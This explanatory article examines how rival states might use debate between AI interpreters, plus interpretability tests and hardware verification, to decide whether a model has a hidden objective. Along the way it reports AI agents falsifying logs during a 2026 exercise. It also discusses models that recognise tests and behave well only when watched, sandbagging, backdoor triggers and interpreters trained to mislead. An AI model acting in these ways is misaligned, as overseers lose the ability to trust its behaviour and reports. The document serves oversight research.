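# Debate between rival states' AI interpreters as a way to verify what an AI model is built to do

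## Why two states would dispute what a neural network is built to do

Debate between AI interpreters is a possible way for two rival states to settle a disagreement about what an AI model owned by one of them is built to do. Each state brings its own AI system for examining neural networks, the two systems argue for opposite answers, and human judges decide a small point that the larger disagreement depends on. No complete specification of this procedure appears to have been published. Its parts come from separate research on AI safety, computational complexity, interpretability and arms control.

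Suppose that one state (the owner state) declares that its model defends power grids against intruders. A rival (the inspecting state) suspects that the model would attack the rival's own grid if it received some signal. A defender and an attacker need much the same knowledge (which controllers run a substation, how they fail, what an intrusion looks like in the logs), so the model's behavior on an ordinary day fits both descriptions equally well. The states disagree about whether the model has a hidden objective, meaning an aim it pursues that its owner has not declared.

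The owner may not know of the aim either, since training can produce behavior that nobody asked for, so even a sincere denial may be wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

### What the weights show

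A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Text or sensor readings enter as a list of numbers, and a typical layer of the network turns the list it receives, x, into a new list, y:

y = f(Wx + b)

W and b are weights, the numbers set by training. The function f is simple and does not change; a common choice replaces every negative number with zero. The list y holds the layer's activations, which change with the input and feed the next layer. Language models add other operations, notably one that mixes information between words, but these too are arithmetic on weights and activations. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

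Programmers write the code that carries out this arithmetic, but training sets the weights. Training starts with random weights, measures how far the network's output falls short of a target, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have done better. After a very large number of these shifts, the network scores well. A grid defender and a grid attacker could therefore have identical code and differ only in their weights.

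In ordinary software, an inspector can hope to find the line of code that checks the date and triggers a harmful action. A neural network may contain the same rule, but spread over thousands of weights that also serve other functions, with nothing to mark it. A state that hands over its network's weights therefore reveals the complete mechanism but gives inspectors almost no explanation of what it is built to do.

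Interpretability researchers try to supply the explanation. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to stand for some concept, and test them by switching a feature off or changing it and watching what the network does. In the grid example, both states might find a feature that responds to the control equipment in the inspecting state's substations. The same measurements would fit different readings (claims about what a network, or a part of it, represents or aims at). On one reading, the feature belongs to a list of targets. On another, the network learned the feature because the manufacturer sells the same equipment worldwide and its manuals were common in the training data.

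### What tests leave open

The obvious alternative is to ignore the internals and watch what the model does. A test can convict: if the model attacks a simulated copy of the rival's grid without any instruction to do so, the owner has some explaining to do. Acquittal is much harder. Suppose the model misbehaves on a share p of all inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random. The chance that every test comes back clean is

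(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes a million tests without misbehaving, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of misbehaving on a given request is below about three in a million. Within that bound, a model that answers a billion requests a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day.

This is also the easier case for testers, because it assumes that the tests resemble the inputs that would make the model misbehave. An owner with something to hide would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences, any of which could be the trigger.

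A state might also cheat on the test itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider what an outsider could learn by querying a state's public AI products. They write that a dishonest party might recognise the test from its prompts or network address and fake the result, though recognising tests may be difficult. They add that outsiders may care about a model's training history and innate properties as well as its behaviour.

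The model might recognise the test too. If its hidden objective is one that discovery would frustrate, good conduct under inspection is just what one should expect from it. In the language of probability, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio

P(clean tests | no hidden objective) / P(clean tests | hidden objective)

If a model reliably behaves well whenever someone is looking, this ratio is close to one, and further clean tests barely change the odds. Tests that are harder to recognise or that cover stranger situations help, but they do not let an inspector conclude that there is nothing to find.

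### Why neither state would accept the other's interpreter

So an inspecting state has reason to look inside the network, but human analysts cannot work through hundreds of billions of weights by hand. The state would want an interpreter, an AI system that examines another network's internals and behaviour and reports what they mean. An interpreter could propose thousands of features and run the interventions to test them in the time a human team needs for a few. The owner state would want one as well, if only to find out what its own network is built to do.

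An interpreter is usually itself a neural network, and its weights are no easier to understand than those of the model it inspects. The state that trained it could have trained it to ignore a certain kind of feature or to report threats in harmless networks, so accepting a rival's interpreter means trusting the rival. Both states have reasons to distort an inspection. An owner with a forbidden model wants a report that clears it. An inspecting state could use a false alarm to keep a competitor's best model off the market, or keep requesting more evidence to learn how the model works.

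Building an interpreter together would not obviously help. Each state would have to verify that the other had not tampered with the interpreter's training, which is the original problem applied to a different network. Even if both states act in good faith, two interpreters trained on different data and with different methods may describe the same feature differently.

### What existing proposals verify

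Proposals for checking AI agreements between states start mostly from hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states can put verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms, the other crucial inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, takes a similar approach. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of a report Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart first published in November 2024, covers three goals: tracking where AI chips are, checking that nobody uses them for large training runs, and certifying the results of model evaluations.

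Baker and colleagues set out the logic most fully. They borrow two terms from computer security, the prover, who tries to show compliance, and the verifier, who checks. For an inspection of the kind at issue here, these are the owner state and the inspecting state. The verifier has four things to establish:

- The prover really did the training and other computing that it declared.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires.
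- The known computing clusters did no large undeclared work.
- There are no hidden clusters.

A regime is about as strong as the weakest of these, since a prover who wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. To cover all four, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They expect that a determined party could circumvent the hardware layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

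Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort, using special-purpose hardware in data centres and a mutually verified facility that runs computations without exposing secrets. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

A dispute about a model's aims falls under the second item on Baker and colleagues' list. Their examples of possible rules include testing models for dangerous "propensities" as well as capabilities, and a propensity is close to an aim. But they ask only how a verifier could run a suite of evaluations on the right model without stealing it, and they leave the design of good evaluations out of scope as an important unsolved problem. Separating the two problems is reasonable. As they point out, one can have perfect tests and no way to run them confidentially,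 and it is just as possible to have a confidential way to run tests but no good tests to run.

The other proposals do not settle the question either. MIRI suggests running mutually approved test code in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, and checking that the weights under test match those in training or deployment, so that nobody can substitute a weaker model. Even if this worked, the tests would rely on a science of evaluation that MIRI considers to be in its early stages. MIRI would also like the written specifications that developers use to train their models' behaviour to include respect for international agreements, but it calls such specifications far from reliable. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation.

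The methods Baker and colleagues describe also focus on large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and can miss smaller uses. For example, they say that checking a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data would be feasible, but checking it on all the data might not be, because a party could break the rule with a small amount of computing. This hardly matters for a cap on computing power, but it matters a lot for hidden objectives, since a short final round of training may be enough to change what a model does in some rare situation. A verified record of nearly the whole training run is therefore compatible with either reading of the grid model.

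The hardware proposals still matter. A debate about a network is worthless if the owner can present one set of weights to the judges and deploy another, and these proposals address that substitution. Baker and colleagues also describe testing that an interpreter could do. They write that confidentiality-preserving technology could run fixed compliance tests or perhaps support iterative testing by humans or AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, although Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current hardware protections. An inspecting state would also need a way to judge an AI agent's findings when the owner state's agent reports the opposite.

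Diplomacy between the United States and China has not addressed what a neural network is built to do. The two countries held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they would meet again by November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the date as 27 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the agenda includes practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the two sides have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans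 involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

### Debate as a form of oversight

The judges in such a dispute would know less about the network than either interpreter does. AI safety researchers have worked on a version of this problem for some years in scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can check a stronger system.

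Debate is one of the methods they have proposed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put it forward in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for humans to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, usually a human, and each attacks the other's claims. The argument narrows until it reaches a crux, a question that the judge can check directly and whose answer decides the debate. The hope is that a false answer needs a false step somewhere, that a capable opponent will find it, and that the judge can recognise the fault once the opponent has pointed it out. For the grid model, a crux might be whether the suspicious feature also responds to the same equipment in a third country. A judge can settle that by looking at a handful of inputs, without needing a view on what the whole network is for.

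Irving and his co-authors designed debate for a setting in which a single developer trains both debaters and rewards them for winning under rules it chooses. Two rival states would each train their own AI interpreter to debate, and neither could inspect the other's training. The state that owns the network would know far more about it at the start, and would have good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret even if it had done nothing wrong. A state might also be unsure of its own interpreter, which could have hidden objectives like any other network.

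For a debate between two untrusted interpreters to work, the true reading must win whether or not the model has a hidden objective. If it has one, the inspecting state's interpreter must find it and convince the judges despite the objections of a capable opponent. If it has none, the owner state's interpreter must defend a claim of absence against an accuser who can always propose somewhere else to look. Harack and colleagues count this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the general challenges of verifying AI agreements, and giving each side an advocate does not remove it.

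## The procedure from access to verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents state their answers at the start and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The game is zero-sum, so one agent can gain only what the other loses.

An agent that switches to a new line of argument loses. In the paper's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and its opponent recommends Bali. The Alaska agent can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, but it cannot withdraw Alaska and propose Hawaii. A debate therefore follows a single path through the possible arguments, which keeps it short. If both agents argue as well as they can, the end of that path is evidence about the arguments they left out.

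Irving and colleagues note that, once training is over, a user can skip the debate and just ask an agent for its answer. Rival states do not trust each other's training, so they would have to hold the debate and accept its result.

The judges would also see very little of the network. When a question is too large to show to a judge, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of it. In their experiment, two agents argued about which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, a simple program, could see only six pixels, and the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This works only if the agents cannot fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. In an inspection, the agents would have to show measurements of the network, and much of the procedure exists to make them trustworthy.

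### Debaters that inspect each other

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, combined debate with transparency tools, which are methods for examining a network's internals. A model, Alice, argues against a copy of itself, Bob, in front of a human judge. Each can use the tools on the other and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking. Hubinger wanted to catch a failure that debate alone might miss, in which a model trained to win debates has some other aim and argues well only because doing so serves that aim.

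He had two doubts about whether this would work. First, one debater has to defend the less likely answer, so it must argue for things it does not believe, and it is unclear what rule would allow that but still exclude dangerous deception. Second, the debaters would need examples of deception to learn from, and supplying them seems to require building the deceptive models that the method is supposed to prevent.

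The phrase "debate on weights" comes from Richard Ngo's 2022 list, *Some conceptual alignment research projects*. Its one line on the idea is a request for a more thorough explanation. One reader comments that the method might give debaters a reason to invent new interpretability tools, since they could win by exposing each other's internals. The same reader objects that deceptive debaters would lose this incentive, and a commenter on *Scalable oversight* similarly points out that the method has to assume debaters want to win.

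Two states inspecting a network would use the tools on a system that takes no part in the debate, which eases Hubinger's doubts a little. An interpreter can argue for the wrong side without confusing the inspection, since nobody is examining the interpreter. A state could also train its interpreter on small networks in which it had planted hidden objectives, without making the interpreter itself deceptive.

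However, the states would lose two advantages of Hubinger's design. His debaters check each other, whereas in an inspection nobody examines either interpreter. His debaters are also copies with the same skills and knowledge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* mentions that the debaters in debate research are usually the same underlying system. Interpreters from rival states could differ greatly in ability, and the more capable one might win even if its reading of the model was worse.

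### An invented dispute

The example from here on is an invented dispute. State A owns a network that checks programmers' code for security weaknesses and suggests repairs. State B, the inspecting state, says that the network gives worse advice when it detects a user from B. B's interpreter has found a feature, F, that is active when the network gives the poor advice, and B interprets F as "user is from B".

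A's interpreter has found the same feature and reads it as "machine-translated text". Most programmers in B write their questions in their own language and run them through translation software, which garbles technical terms, so the network misinterprets the questions and gives worse advice. If A is right, the network is a poor product but has no hidden objective.

Both readings predict that F will be active on most messages from B and that programmers there will get worse advice, so the evidence that started the dispute cannot settle it.

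### The sequence of steps

Nobody appears to have published the full sequence below. The debating steps adapt rules from *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which human debaters argued over physics puzzles. The commitment and the sealed facility adapt Cankaya's design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. Neither source applies its method to a debate about another network's aims.

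| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the question | B's allegation and A's denial | Both governments | A yes-or-no question |
| 2. Fix the weights | The network's weights | State A | A commitment, which both states keep |
| 3. Open the facility | The weights, both interpreters and a common set of tools | Technicians from both states | Equal access to the network |
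| 4. File opening readings | Results of the interpreters' experiments | Both interpreters | Two rival readings |
| 5. Split the readings | The two readings | Both interpreters | A few sub-claims on each side |
| 6. Challenge | The sub-claims | Each interpreter, against the other | A list of agreed claims and a list of disputed ones |
| 7. Select a crux | The disputed claims | Whichever party the rules name | One narrow question |
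| 8. Test the crux | The crux and each side's prediction | The judges, using the facility's computers | A measurement |
| 9. Deliver the verdict | The measurement and the last round of argument | The judges | An answer to the question in step 1 |

The wording of the question could decide the outcome before anyone looks at the network. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one clearly right answer for anyone who understood the problem. Several promising questions failed because, while preparing the dishonest side, they found that it had a reasonable case. "Does F mean 'user is from B' or 'machine-translated text'?" has the same defect, since F might respond to both, or to something else such as odd grammar. A better question is "Does the network give worse security advice because it has detected a user from B?" A's reading of F then becomes one argument for "no".

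Barnes and colleagues also avoided questions whose answer experts could observe but not explain. They had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what the toy did, but none of them could find a convincing reason for it. Similarly, interpretability researchers can often show that switching off a feature changes a network's behaviour without knowing why. An inspection can still work without some of these explanations if the final question is about a measurement the judges can see for themselves.

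### Fixing the weights and opening the facility

In step 2, state A publishes a short fingerprint of the network:

c = H(W, r)

W is the full list of weights, r is a secret random number, and H is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string. Changing one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of weights that produce the same one. The random number stops B from testing guesses about the weights against c. When A later loads the weights into the facility, the computers there recompute the string and compare it with c, which B has kept.

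If A made its first commitment only after hearing the allegation, it could retrain the network beforehand and submit a clean version. Cankaya uses commitments mainly for records of data-centre traffic, but one of the draft's example treaty rules would cover this case. It would require developers to commit to every saved version of a model during and after training. The states would then only have to agree on which earlier commitment they were arguing about.

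In Cankaya's design, a prover that cannot produce data matching its commitment fails the check outright. Under the same rule, A would lose without a debate if it could not produce weights matching its commitment. The commitment does not prove that A deploys those weights, so the states would still need the hardware checks that Baker and colleagues describe.

The facility in Cankaya's draft stands inside the prover's own data centre, connected to the outside only by a few closely monitored links. It contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The groups all receive the same inputs, and no result leaves until their outputs agree exactly. Rounding errors depend on details such as software versions and how the prover divides a calculation between processors, so the prover has to declare these details in advance. Cankaya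 expects AI "inspector agents" to do some of the checking, though not to argue against each other. Deciding what the facility may release about the network is harder, since B would like to learn as much as possible.

Equal access is easy to arrange when the evidence is fixed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which two language models, both given the whole of a detective story, argue over who is guilty. But interpreters produce their evidence by running experiments on the network, so equal access would require the same weights, tools and computing time, and probably a shared log of every experiment. Without the log, an interpreter could run a thousand experiments and show the judges only the one that supported its case. A would still have a head start even with equal access.

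### From opening readings to verdict

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, both debaters file their arguments at the same time. Each supports its position with two to four claims, and the whole argument has to fit into 250 characters. B's interpreter might file these:

- F is active for users from B, however they write.
- Switching F on makes the advice worse, even when the question stays the same.

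A's interpreter might answer with these:

- F is active on machine-translated text from any country.
- The advice gets worse because the network misunderstands garbled technical terms.

Each interpreter then files objections to the other's claims. The side that receives an objection can either concede it, which makes it part of that side's argument, or challenge it and stake the debate on it. A's interpreter might concede that switching F on makes the advice worse, since a network that misclassifies a question as garbled text may well give a vaguer answer. The two sides would then argue only about what F responds to.

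Some experiments, such as the one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), forbid concessions and require debaters to argue for their assigned statement to the end. That rule would be wasteful in an inspection, because the judges do not have to examine a point that both sides accept. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest, and therefore to take any agreed claim as true. Rival states cannot be sure that either interpreter is honest, and two interpreters with hidden objectives of their own might agree on something false.

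In the detective-story experiment, debaters may not introduce new evidence in rebuttals. This keeps either side from being surprised by evidence it has no time to answer, but an interpreter will often need a new experiment to expose a false claim. An inspection might do better to admit any new experiment that the other side has had time to repeat.

If several objections are still in dispute, the debaters spend the next round on only one of them. The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds or when no disputed objections remain. In the terms of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge tests a local claim as a proxy for a global one. In the example, the crux might be whether F is active when programmers from B write without translation software.

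Barnes and colleagues did not settle who should choose the objection and, to be cautious, let the dishonest debater choose. They knew which debater was dishonest because they had assigned the roles. Nobody knows this in an inspection, so the procedure has to reach the right answer whichever side chooses.

To test the crux, the judges order a measurement, such as how active F is on a particular set of messages. Both interpreters should file a prediction beforehand, so that neither can reinterpret the result to suit itself. Cankaya suggests a precaution for a similar situation, in which a fast but untrusted computer repeats one of the prover's calculations. The computer never receives the result the prover claimed, so it cannot fake a match. The computer that runs the crux test could likewise have no access to the predictions.

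Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The rule is harsh because A's interpreter could be right about the network and still lose by defending one bad sub-claim. Barnes and colleagues adopted it after looser formats had failed. In their early debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The researchers wanted rules that would let judges find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but they do not report having met that target.

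### Rules that the states would have to choose

Instead of holding a debate, the states could let one interpreter, presumably A's, explain the network to the judges. Researchers call this consultancy. In the version in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a consultant presents its case, answers the judge's questions and then gives its final evidence.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show what a second debater adds. Suppose that the judge can run a quick check, H, on a question q and an argument x. A single prover can establish claims of the form

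∃x H(q, x)

which means that some argument x passes the check. B's interpreter could show in this way that a particular message makes the network misbehave. If an opponent may reply with y, the debaters can also establish claims of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some argument passes the check whatever the opponent replies. One prover lets the judge settle the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Two debaters with enough turns extend this to PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe to be much larger. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates before humans.

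Experiments that compare debate with consultancy can overstate debate's advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The paper instead studies whether a critic helps a judge check an answer that another model has proposed. Between states, however, a consultant that defends an answer regardless of its own view is realistic. A would have every reason to train an interpreter that defends A's network whatever it finds, and B would want a critic present.

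The states would also have to decide whether the interpreters submit their arguments in turn or at the same time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* uses turns, with one debater, then the other, then the judge, for three rounds. Barnes and colleagues preferred simultaneous filing because they worried about the advantage of speaking first or last. They had also noticed that a dishonest debater did well when it framed the problem and its opponent only attacked that frame. In the example, A's interpreter might open with a long account of how translation software works, and every later argument would then be about translation. Simultaneous filing gives B's interpreter an equal chance to frame the dispute, and the two governments don't have to agree on who goes first.

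Cross-examination can help the judge catch a debater who shifts between meanings of a vague term. "Machine-translated text" could mean text that translation software produced, or any text that reads as if it had been. A's interpreter could use the broad meaning to explain why F is active for a programmer in B who writes awkwardly without software, then return to the narrow meaning to argue that F has nothing to do with where users come from. Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has not seen the later arguments, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit them. If the answers conflict, the questioner can show the conflict to the judge.

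Human debaters can't be copied, but saving copies of AI interpreters is straightforward, as long as each state lets the other question them inside the facility. The theoretical case for cross-examination is weaker between states, because Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other, so the honest one can predict the dishonest one's answers. B's interpreter would have to find them out by asking. Barnes and colleagues also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

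The last choice is which side has the burden of proof. The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) put the whole burden on one debater, Alice, who wins only if her original answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Otherwise her opponent, Bob, wins. If B had this burden in an inspection, a model with a well-hidden objective would pass whenever B's interpreter failed to find it. If A had it, A could lose even when honest, because it could not rule out every possible trigger.

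The states could instead make each side prove the claims it files. B's interpreter would have to show that F responds to users from B, and A's interpreter would have to show that F responds to translated text. The states would still need to agree in advance on who wins if both fail. They could also borrow another rule from the mathematics debate, where Alice cannot rely on an advanced result without proving it, because she might have made it up. Under a similar rule, A's interpreter could not cite training records that only A has seen.

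## What a judge can check about a reading

A judge can test the reading that F means "user is from B" only by checking for something that should happen if that reading is right and should not happen if the rival reading is right. No instrument can show the judge what F means. Arms inspectors, by contrast, have often had something physical to measure. They used neutron signatures to tell apart two Soviet missiles that had an identical first stage, only one of which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. A model's weights give no comparable signal, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out.

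A crux of this kind can be about how the network behaves on new inputs, which inputs activate a feature, what happens when the feature is switched off, or which training data produced it. Researchers developed tests of all four kinds to study networks, and using them to settle a dispute between states is hypothetical.

### Predicting what the network will do

An explanation is faithful, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), if it makes the model's answers to similar inputs easier to predict. In the paper's test, an observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without an explanation, and predicts the answer to a slightly different question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, express the benefit as a difference:

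U = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Suppose the judges correctly predict whether the network will miss a security weakness for 55% of new messages before reading B's account of F, and for 80% after reading it. Then U is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points.

For this crux, B's interpreter might predict that a programmer in B who writes fluent English will get worse advice than a programmer elsewhere who sends the same code. A's interpreter would predict equally good advice for both, and worse advice for anyone who uses translation software. The judges need the predictions in advance, some messages that neither interpreter has tried, and the network's replies, but they don't need to look inside the network.

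For the same reason, a correct prediction is weak evidence of what is inside the network. An interpreter that has run thousands of experiments could learn to predict the network's behaviour and attach any account of F to its predictions, just as sailors could forecast weather from a red sky without knowing anything about the atmosphere. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written explanations on several prediction tasks, but acknowledged that a language model that read the original input would probably do well on all of them. Judges who have B's reading should therefore be compared with judges who have a plain summary of the network's past behaviour instead.

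### Checking when the feature is active

The evidence that started the dispute came mostly from people who were both in B and using translation software. To separate these two factors, the judges need messages from people in B who don't use translation software and from people outside B who do. Suppose they collect 1,600 messages, 400 of each type in the table below, and each message contains code with one planted security weakness. The figures in the table are invented and show the share of messages on which F is active.

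| | Translated by software | Written directly in English |
|---|---|---|
| From B | 92% | 88% |
| From elsewhere | 9% | 6% |

The share is more than 80 points higher for messages from B and only about 4 points higher for translated messages, which favours B's reading. If A were right, the high figures would fill the left-hand column instead of the top row. If only translated messages from B had activated F, both readings would be in doubt, and F might be responding to the particular errors that translation software makes with B's language.

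The judges should draw the messages at random and decide in advance how strong a response must be to count as active. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often report results on carefully selected examples. An interpreter that showed only the twenty messages with the strongest response could make a feature that responds to many different things look as if it stood for one.

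An interpreter's method of finding the feature can also mislead. A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. A powerful probe may compute where a user comes from by itself, even if the network never does. To control for this, Barez and colleagues describe training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. A score of 94% on real labels shows almost nothing about the network if the probe also scores 91% on random ones, but if it scores only 52% on those, the network probably contains the information.

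Probes can be very good at detection. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on a model with a planted trigger, which behaved normally when the year was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. They built the probe from simple pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, although the prompts used to build it did not include the trigger.

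But a network can encode that a user is from B as a by-product of processing the text, without any later layer using that information. F could also respond to something else that is common in B, such as a local software library. The table rules out translation as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out these two possibilities.

### Switching the feature off

To find out whether F affects the advice, the judges can run all 1,600 messages twice, once normally and once with F switched off. The score is the percentage of planted weaknesses that the network finds and repairs correctly. The two invented outcomes below are both compatible with the activation figures above.

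| Messages | Outcome 1, F left alone | Outcome 1, F off | Outcome 2, F left alone | Outcome 2, F off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From B, translated | 58 | 78 | 62 | 62 |
| From B, direct | 64 | 84 | 86 | 86 |
| Elsewhere, translated | 80 | 80 | 62 | 62 |
| Elsewhere, direct | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

In outcome 1, users from B score 22 points lower than others, whether or not they use translation software. Switching F off reduces the gap to 2 points. Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a component is by the share of a behaviour that disappears without it, which for the gap gives

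1 − (gap with F off) / (gap with F left alone) = 1 − 2/22 ≈ 0.91

With 400 messages of each type, the standard error of a gap is about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the remaining 2 points but not the original 22. A was right that translation makes the advice worse, but the effect is only 6 points and doesn't involve F, so B wins.

In outcome 2, users from B get the same advice as anyone else who writes in the same way, and switching F off changes nothing. B's original complaint was still accurate. If 80% of messages from B are translated but only 10% of those from elsewhere, the average score is 67 for users in B and 84 for the rest, and the whole difference comes from translation. B's interpreter was right that F tracks where users come from. But the states agreed to ask whether the network gives worse advice because it has detected a user from B, and on this evidence it does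 not.

Two checks would make outcome 1 more convincing. Barez and colleagues recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison. If switching off an arbitrary feature also closes most of the gap, the gap can't be attributed to F in particular. They also measure specificity, the effect on the behaviour in question divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If switching F off changes the advice to users from B by 20 points, explanations of code by 2 and the writing of new code by 3, the specificity is 20/25, or 0.8. A low figure would suggest that the intervention had damaged the network generally.

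The states would have to agree on what turning F "off" means. The judges could set F to zero, to its average value or to its value on some other message, and the result may depend on which they choose. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that scores from such experiments are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices of method. If each interpreter could choose its own method, both might get results that supported their own readings.

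A more serious difficulty arises if the 22-point gap remains when F is off. Something else might be causing it, or the network might have a second feature that does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal components A and B each copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B

Switching off either component alone changes nothing, because the other one still carries the signal. An inspector who tested only component A would conclude that the network does not use it. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, since "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple. Forcing a component on can show that an explanation is incomplete. If the input is 0 and the inspector sets component B to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas an explanation that mentions only component A predicts 0. The judges could similarly force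 feature F on for users outside state B and see whether the advice those users get becomes worse. They could also switch F off together with any other feature that responds to users from state B.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about interventions such as forcing a feature on. Makelov and colleagues warned that these can activate dormant pathways, which the network does not normally use. The experiment then produces the predicted effect even though the explanation of how the network works is wrong. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for developers, but judges have to decide what the network does when nobody intervenes.

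Several kinds of explanation that seem convincing have done badly in causal tests. Barez and colleagues list saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a model but can highlight parts the model is insensitive to. Attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier word, correlate only weakly with causal importance. Sutter and colleagues found that a complex enough mapping can make even a network with random weights appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

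Other explanations pass only some of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal, and an AI-written explanation suggested that the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted the difference into a change to the model's activations, and applied it. The model then switched to "mouse" or a rhyme for it roughly half the time. The model probably was planning to use "rabbit", but the judges would need to agree beforehand whether half counts as a pass.

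### Finding the cause in the training data

A crux about the training record concerns whether the data contain something that would have taught the network what the reading attributes to it. The judges need the relevant documents and proof that the owner trained on them. A commitment to the data made during training would provide that proof. Ideally, the judges would also see the results of training a small network with and without those documents.

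Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the dispute over F. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The AI-written explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

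The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on these examples would benefit from guessing where a user came from. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

The discovery supported the reading and also gave an innocent explanation for how the feature arose. If A found similar examples behind F, it would have good evidence that it never meant to treat users from B differently, but B's reading of F would still be right.

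The training record is less useful for choosing between rival readings. Suppose A presents 30,000 training examples in which a garbled question from B received a poor answer. The network could have learned to give poor answers to garbled text, or to people from B. If all the garbled questions came from B, the data support both readings equally, and only tests on the finished network can show which it learned.

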